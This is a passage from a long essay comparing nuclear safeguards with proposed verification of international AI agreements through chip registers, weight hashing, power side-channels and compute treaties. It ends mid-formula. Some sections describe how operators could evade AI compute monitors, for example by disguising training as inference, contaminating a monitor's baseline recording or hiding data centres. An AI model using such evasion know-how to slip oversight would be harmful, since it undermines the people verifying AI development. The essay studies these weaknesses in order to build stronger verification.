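The outside world learned of Syria's nuclear project when Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007. Western intelligence services later told the IAEA that the building had housed an unfinished nuclear reactor, and named three more suspect sites. Syria denied it. The IAEA did not use its power to demand a special inspection, but it asked for documents. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed it as material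 for acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011, nearly four years after the building was destroyed, the IAEA concluded that it was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Libya and Iran also built secret nuclear facilities under the basic safeguards agreement without the IAEA noticing. But when North Korea opened its declared facilities under the same type of agreement in 1992, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. They caught this because they could test a specific claim against physical samples. The discovery did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

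### Bombs without a declared test

South Africa and Israel both built nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test. Neither had joined the 1968 treaty, so neither was violating it. Their programmes show how long the existence of a finished arsenal can remain uncertain when inspectors have no right to look for it.

A Soviet satellite nearly exposed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in 1977, when it photographed preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from several governments but went on to build six warheads. Foreign governments strongly suspected that the programme existed but had no public proof until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built the weapons and dismantled them.

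By then South Africa had joined the treaty, and the IAEA had to check whether the country's declaration of fissile material was complete. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared the uranium it should have produced with the uranium they could find. They found no sign that anything was missing. This is probably the best precedent for confirming that a state has given up the bomb, and the verification required a government that wanted inspectors to succeed.

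American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona several times in the 1960s and reported no evidence of weapons work, although an underground plant at the site was designed to separate plutonium. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper.

The IAEA still inspects a few items in Israel under a narrower agreement that covers only the items it lists. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's finding that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful activities that year. All three countries have nuclear weapons, but the finding is correct because it covers only those items. A clean inspection therefore means little unless one knows what the inspectors were allowed to examine.

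### What a clean inspection shows

An inspection that finds nothing should reduce concern about a hidden programme. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the programme seemed beforehand and how likely the inspectors were to find it if it existed.

Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a weapons programme, and inspections would find such a programme 60 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 countries in the same position, 100 would have a programme, and inspectors would find 60 of these and miss 40. Assuming for simplicity that inspectors never raise a false alarm, the other 900 would also get a clean result. So 40 of the 940 countries with a clean result, or 4.3 per cent, would be hiding a programme.

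With *p* for the probability before the inspection and *d* for the chance of detection, the general rule is

probability after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The estimate before the inspection makes a large difference.

| Probability before | After a clean result, 60 per cent detection | After a clean result, 90 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
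| 30% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 61.5% | 28.6% |

A modest inspection that finds nothing leaves very little doubt about a country nobody suspected, but if most analysts already believed the country was cheating, they will still think it probably is. Two governments that began with different levels of suspicion can therefore accept the inspectors' report in full and still disagree about what to do.

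More inspections help only if they add new information. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret programme exists, and two independent rounds of inspection each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, finding nothing in both rounds would lower that probability to 1.7 per cent. But rounds of inspection are rarely independent. If the secret plant is not on the list of sites in the first year, inspectors who visit the same sites in the second year will miss it again.

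The probability of detection is the weakest part of the calculation. Inspectors can calculate the chance of finding an empty can among 200, but nobody can do the same for an undeclared plant in a large country, because the chance of finding one depends on spies, defectors and luck. A state that hides things well also lowers that chance by an amount outsiders don't know.

### Iraq in 2003

American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that after 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched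 the country with full access and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

Some of the error came from the starting estimate. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme before, and inspectors had missed it for years, so it was reasonable to begin with a high probability that it was hiding one again. An analyst who started at 80 per cent, and gave the inspectors a 60 per cent chance of finding a programme if one existed, would still put the probability at 62 per cent after they found nothing.

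Inspectors' failure to find Iraq's programme before 1991 also encouraged analysts to doubt that later inspections could find anything. This made it easier to believe in 2003 that Iraq had a programme when it did not. If the analyst thought Iraq so skilled at concealment that inspectors had only a 20 per cent chance of finding a programme, the estimated probability that one existed would be 76 per cent after a clean result, hardly lower than before. An analyst who keeps lowering the estimated chance of detection whenever inspectors find nothing will never learn from inspections.

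The 2003 inspections in Iraq were much stronger than those of the 1980s. Inspectors could go anywhere, and foreign governments gave them leads. The inspectors also checked specific claims. The United States had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the IAEA judged that they were for artillery rockets. It also found that documents purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forged.

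These findings should have lowered the estimated probability of a programme for two reasons. The inspectors had not found one, and they had discredited some of the evidence that made one seem likely in the first place. Suppose the loss of that evidence had reduced the starting estimate from 80 to 50 per cent, and that inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding a programme of any size. Finding nothing would then have reduced the estimate to about 9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the case that Iraq had a nuclear programme had clearly become much weaker by March 2003, and further months of inspection would have weakened it more.

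Even so, a government that insisted on near certainty could have said in good faith that 9 per cent was too high.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran is the main unresolved case, and it involves uranium that inspectors had already counted. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures in PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium*. If all of it was at 60 per cent, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Weapons grade is roughly 90 per cent, so the uranium would probably need further enrichment before use in a practical weapon.

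Inspectors had already lost track of some equipment. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other devices that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stock of centrifuges and their parts, and would not be able to restore it. A state with uncounted centrifuges could in principle install them at a secret site.

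On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran has not said what happened to it. Some may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some. Satellites can photograph a blocked tunnel or a lorry but cannot measure how much uranium is inside.

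An agreement reached in Cairo to restart inspections failed, and Iran told the IAEA on 20 November 2025 that it considered the deal terminated (IAEA, 2026). In February 2026, the agency reported that it could not provide information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (The Journal, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment*). A second war began on 28 February, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

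In November 2026 the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

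Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the interruption would mean blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has also refused to send its enriched uranium to another country as part of a deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

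The agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by the November meeting inspectors had not verified this stock for seventeen months. The missing inspections are not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, or that it isn't. In the calculation above, a site that inspectors never reach has a detection chance of zero, so the probability of a secret programme does not change.

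If inspectors return, they will have to rebuild the account. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would settle most of the question about the old stock, but a smaller total would be hard to interpret because bombing could have scattered some of the material. Neither result would account for the centrifuges. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials said success would depend on how much access inspectors get.

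### The record up to 2023

Baker's review of nuclear verification groups the agreements into those against proliferation, those limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system is the basic safeguards agreement together with the Additional Protocol.

The earlier, weaker system relied on safeguards under the basic agreement alone. It missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons-related research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the 1968 treaty. None acquired a bomb while still a member, and the review found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Fear of detection may well have pushed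 cheating from declared sites to hidden ones, which cost more and take longer to build.

Baker found one allegation of serious secret cheating under the superpower treaties with extensive inspection: the American charge that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. The United States made the accusation about five years after the missile's development began. Five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively counts this as adequate monitoring, since the discovery came before Russia had gained a large advantage. The same delay would have been too long for a weapon that gave a large advantage within five years.

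The clean record of the strongest safeguards is encouraging but rests on very few attempts to cheat. By Baker's count, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, though Iran denies that it sought a weapon. The IAEA detected undeclared activity there. Samples from three suspect sites contained processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, and satellite images contradicted its claim that one site had been inactive. But other governments had supplied at least some of the leads, and the agency could not establish the details. One detected case is weak evidence of how often safeguards catch secret programmes, because a system that caught only half of them would have an even chance of producing the same record.

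States also choose whether to accept the protocol, and those planning to cheat have the most reason to refuse it. The states under the strictest inspection may therefore include few cheats. Some governments may have decided against building a bomb because they expected inspectors to find out, but that success for safeguards would not appear in the record.

Baker acknowledges that nobody can count failures that remain secret, but gives two reasons to think there are not many. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which secret weapons do little to provide. Governments also change, and new leaders sometimes expose what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa. Both reasons are stronger evidence against hidden arsenals than against hidden programmes. A government that spent several years on enrichment, gave up and destroyed the evidence would have no reason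 to tell anyone, and its inspection record would look the same as that of a country that had never tried.

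## The case that AI development can be verified through chips

Nuclear inspectors have been most successful at counting a material that every bomb needs. Many AI verification researchers want to do the same with the chips used to train AI models. Their case starts from how developers train frontier models today, using thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months and draw as much power as a town. Algorithms and data matter too, but people can send them between computers as files, whereas chips are physical objects that have to be made in a factory.

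### The counterpart of fissile material

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. Monitors at a few chip factories could therefore record almost every new chip before it reached a customer. Baker points out that uranium sources and nuclear facilities are spread much more widely than the chip supply chain.

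Chips are also easier to count than the plutonium in a processing plant, because they are separate objects, often with a serial number burned into them. An inspector who finds 9,999 chips when the register lists 10,000 knows that one is missing.

In other respects, chips are harder to check than nuclear material. Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart to the uranium particles that reveal an enrichment plant. The same chips can also run a permitted model and later train a forbidden one. An inspector who finds plutonium still in storage knows it has not gone into a bomb, but one who finds every chip must still work out what each was used for.

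### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to finish one in 90 days. Treaty drafters usually count in H100s, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The definitions in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a draft treaty, rate 16 of them at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. No developer keeps its chips fully busy, so assume they do useful work 40 per cent of the time:

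10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Adding a fifth for cooling and other equipment brings the site's total to about 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of use and for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second, and its server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts.

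| Chip | Time spent on useful work | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 30% | 43,300 | 66 MW |
| H100 | 40% | 32,500 | 50 MW |
| H100 | 50% | 26,000 | 40 MW |
| B200 | 30% | 19,100 | 41 MW |
| B200 | 40% | 14,300 | 31 MW |
| B200 | 50% | 11,400 | 25 MW |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Developers who train with less precise 8-bit numbers would need roughly half as many chips. A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. About 4,000 H100s and 6 megawatts would be enough to finish the same run in two years, so a limit on operations has to cover small sites that run for a long time as well as large ones.

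### Baker's argument from the nuclear record

Baker reviewed nuclear verification to find out whether states could verify agreements on AI, and did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. The review considers rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through features built into the chips. Baker also asked which of the objections negotiators had raised to nuclear inspection would cause trouble again for AI agreements. Secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent seemed the most serious.

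Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal their models or reveal where sensitive data centres are. But nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Engineers would first have to find ways to inspect a chip without exposing the model on it. Baker argues that states would then be left with the worry of having foreign inspectors in the building at all, which they have accepted before.

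Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting the data centres used for the largest training runs would cost about the same as non-proliferation inspections or less, counting both the inspectors' budget and the disruption to the sites. New chip features would cost extra, but Baker hopes that research and narrow rules could keep the total at a level states have already paid.

The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and spread to all of a state's declared facilities. The superpowers at first watched each other only from a distance, then accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and later for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that is easy to extend. The IAEA adopted changes much faster when a majority vote could approve them than when each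 national legislature had to ratify them.

The argument shows fairly well that states have overcome political obstacles of this kind before, but it cannot show that the engineers will succeed. Baker calls the preparations "tall orders" and says nuclear history offers no obvious guide to inspecting software or computer hardware. States accepted nuclear inspection after they had seen what the weapons could do. AI security is a lower priority for most of them, so they may be less willing to make the same concessions.

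### A register and a random sample

The simplest mechanism is a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one in which owners report each chip and its location to a central regulator, and the record is updated with every sale. No international body keeps such a register. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools and rated a compulsory list of data centre hardware as low in feasibility for now, because no organisation has the power to demand one.

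The closest proposal under discussion is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require exporters of advanced AI chips to include some means of detecting whether anyone has diverted them. Inspections, company statements or location "pings" could qualify. In a ping, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

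The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the text in November. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, fairly criticizes the version that a House committee passed for mentioning only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

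Inspectors need not visit every chip on a register. Suppose 1 per cent of the registered chips are breaking the rules, and inspectors pick 300 at random. Each pick has a 0.99 chance of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance that all 300 are innocent is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. With *p* for the share of chips in violation and *k* for the number of checks, the rule is

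chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of chips in violation and hardly at all on the size of the register. If that share stays the same, 300 checks work about as well for three million chips as for thirty thousand. The 32,500 H100s in the earlier example would make up 1 per cent of a register of 3.25 million. But if the register held 10 million, they would make up about a third of 1 per cent, and inspectors would need some 920 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

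The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a misused chip. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding one with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The calculation further assumes that the misused chips are on the register. Inspectors who check only registered chips have no chance of finding those in an unreported warehouse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

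### Records of what the chips computed

An inspector standing in front of a chip needs some evidence of what it did last month. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should keep a record. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software copies that slice at random moments and calculates a hash from it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the original. The developer keeps the copy, and the inspector later reads the hash from the chip or from a trusted server.

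The developer must also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to it. Inspectors then test the transcript in a secure setting without repeating the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original. Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very hard to invent a false transcript that ends in exactly the right weights, but leaves the proof to later research.

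A developer with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit accepts this and relies on inspectors to examine a sample of chips for physical damage. To evade them, a developer would have to tamper with thousands of chips and leave no trace on any that the inspectors chose.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the world would need if there were 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. The goal is a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. A run completed in one month would occupy about one chip in 7,900. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95 per cent of the chips involved would hold at least one from that month. Inspectors would then have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips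 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips and shrinks as the forbidden runs get larger. With the same stock, catching runs of 10²⁶ operations would take about 23 inspectors. But the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run passed the limit looks the same as one from a legal run.

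Nobody has built the whole system, but Nvidia has used similar built-in software to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, which suggests that parts of it are practical. Many existing chips lack the security features the system needs. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, and expected to exempt some chips at first.

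### Ten methods from 2024

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods, including some that don't rely on the chips' own records, by whose cooperation they require.

| Cooperation required | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing | Heat and cooling equipment seen from above |
| | Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors and local people |
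| | Energy monitoring | Electricity reaching a site |
| | Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips and parts |
| | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases |
| The suspected state | Data centre inspections | Size of the site and the hardware in it |
| | Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips produced |
| | AI developer inspections | Interviews, documents, training transcripts and perhaps code |
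| Chip makers | Location tracking | Automatic reports of where a chip is |
| | Chip-based reporting | Automatic notice of forbidden use |

Nuclear treaties have long relied on spies and satellites for detection and on IAEA inspectors for confirmation. The methods that depend on chip makers have no real nuclear counterpart, because plutonium, unlike a chip, cannot run software. These methods are also the least developed, and Wasil and colleagues say their real-world effectiveness is unknown.

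The established methods depend on the undeveloped ones. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and inspectors can count the chips in it, but neither method can reveal what the chips compute. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips also logged their activity.

They concede that each method has weaknesses. An operator could put the building underground, release its heat into a lake, or buy equipment through shell companies. They propose combining methods so that one catches what another misses. This works well when the weaknesses are unrelated, but a state that could secretly manufacture its own chips would escape customs checks, financial monitoring, factory inspections and location tracking.

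### Layered proposals

The most detailed successor to these papers is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that

- the models and outputs a developer declares are genuine
- those models have the properties the rules require
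- known data centres are doing no undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

A cheat would look for whichever of these is easiest to fake. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence that could each address all four tasks. Three would come from security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

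The sensor layer works by what the report calls compute accounting. Computers that both sides trust re-run parts of the declared work to confirm that it is real and find out how much computation it took. The sensors show roughly how much computation the chips performed in total. Inspectors then compare the two:

unexplained computation = total estimated from sensors − total in declared work

This is much the same calculation that the IAEA does for plutonium, and measurement error is a problem for both. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

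*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway to help inspectors check known data centres. The gateway would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash of everything that passed. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, so they could not read the traffic. They could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to reproduce the matching data in a secure facility. By the sampling rule above, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

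Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because a passive piece of glass splits the light in the cable and lets the operator check what the inspectors receive. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the run itself. The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

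### Tests on real chips

Researchers have built and tested one part of these schemes, a method for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing from its electrical activity. Training updates the model's weights at regular intervals, and each update shows up in the chip's power draw. Inference, or running a finished model, has no such updates.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they tested software trained on the others, and it detected three of the four at least 99 per cent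 of the time. The fourth disguise mixed other work into a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The software detected it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, but adding a second test for the weight updates raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own readings instead of an outside probe. Their method was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip but only 43 per cent accurate against a similar disguise. An operator might also falsify the chips' readings.

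Both methods need examples of forbidden training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that does not, again on one H200. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

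The monitor's reliability depends on the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are making that recording, the monitor may classify training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss one form of hidden training. It also raised no extra alarms on declared work that might have warned the inspectors.

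A real data centre would be a much harder test. Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 32,500 chips would produce about 3,700 an hour, although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at the same time.

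In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design, the company that hosted Kimpson's chip, compares the remaining work with the American research programme that produced the Vela satellites. A plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

### From computation to capability

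These methods can confirm the amount of computation most easily. If inspectors know how many chips a developer has at a site and how much power the chips drew, they can calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run there. Current sensors may also show the kind of computation, such as training or inference. Neither measurement shows what the resulting model can do, because a developer with better data or algorithms may get a much better model from the same number of operations.

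Inspectors would learn more from Shavit's transcripts, which identify a particular model and the data used to train it. They could then run agreed tests on that model, but the tests are a separate technology with limits that the chips do not help overcome. Chip checks also do not show where a model went after training, since anyone who has the weights can copy them undetected.

Baker and colleagues note that proving a model took fewer than a set number of operations does not prove that the limit addresses the danger.

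### Draft treaties based on compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) turns these mechanisms into a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. The treaty would leave training runs below 10²² operations unrestricted, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban new ones above 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

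Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored cluster of this size poses little threat to the ban. However, it would pass 10²² operations in 18 days, so the approval rule for smaller runs would be hard to enforce.

The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal under the treaty. A low limit also leaves inspectors less room for error. If they misjudged the total computation at a site with 100,000 H100s by 1 per cent, the error over 90 days would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far too little for a run of 10²⁶ but three times the treaty's limit.

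Many of the proposed verification methods come from arms control. MIRI cites START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, as a precedent for gathering chips in known places and sharing technical data, and takes short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature to rely on, so inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. A facility whose chips inspectors could not verify would have to shut down. The commentary in *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, would allow special arrangements for military and intelligence data centres, but admits that other countries might find this unfair.

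The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers reach the same capability with less computation. And it provides for tests of new models, and the results would help the treaty's technical body update the limits.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give governments a reason to accept oversight, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering access to nuclear technology. The agreement would put less pressure on a state that can make its own chips.

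Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states do not yet have the political will for their treaty. They also accept that, because the treaty leaves the world's chips in place, a country that openly broke it might be able to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If states instead dismantled the chips and chip factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the permitted uses of AI.

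## The case that the nuclear model misleads

The chip-based proposals assume that governments should limit who can build the most powerful AI, that an international agency should enforce the limit, and that inspectors could verify compliance. Critics of the nuclear comparison often reject all three assumptions together, but most of their arguments address only one. For example, a critic who thinks AI will spread regardless of what governments do can still accept all of Baker's findings about inspections, and one who doubts that inspectors could ever check AI may still want to limit it by other means.

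### Limiting who has the technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the nuclear comparison inflates hopes of controlling the spread of AI.

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, so governments that restrict it give up fairly little. AI is useful in almost every industry, and Horowitz and Kahn expect its most common military uses to be applications such as decision support, not weapons. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more physicists, and governments don't regulate physics degrees the way they regulate weapons.

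Nuclear suppliers can also deny buyers the materials they need. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, in which a few countries decide who may buy. A cartel works only if buyers cannot get the goods elsewhere, and every refusal gives them a reason to develop a substitute. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get elsewhere. Chips are the closest counterpart in AI, but smugglers have already taken many to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalent ones, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

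Critics of the nuclear model also argue that a single old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If open models that trail the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, limiting frontier models would control little that matters.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and AI would then have the all-or-nothing value of nuclear weapons. They call the concept of superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, however. OpenAI's 2023 proposal covered superintelligence and excluded weaker models. The two sides therefore disagree less about ordinary AI than about whether superintelligence is coming.

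*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, suggests that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. For AI that is risky but easy to get, it suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a better model. Both descriptions fit AI today, because a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips but anyone can download a somewhat weaker model.

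Klyman and Piliero (2024) raise a different objection to the aim in *AI and the A-bomb*. They argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. They cite American arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no such line, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

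The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology is less clear than it is made to sound. France separates plutonium from used fuel for its power stations, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line lies. States negotiated that line, and they could in principle negotiate one for AI. But nuclear inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation, and a harmless model may need more of it than a dangerous one.

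### A limit that buys less each year

The IAEA has counted 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity for decades. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed limit gets weaker. If a model now takes *C* operations and the legal limit is *L*, the time until a developer can build an equally capable model within the limit is

halving time × log₂(*C* / *L*)

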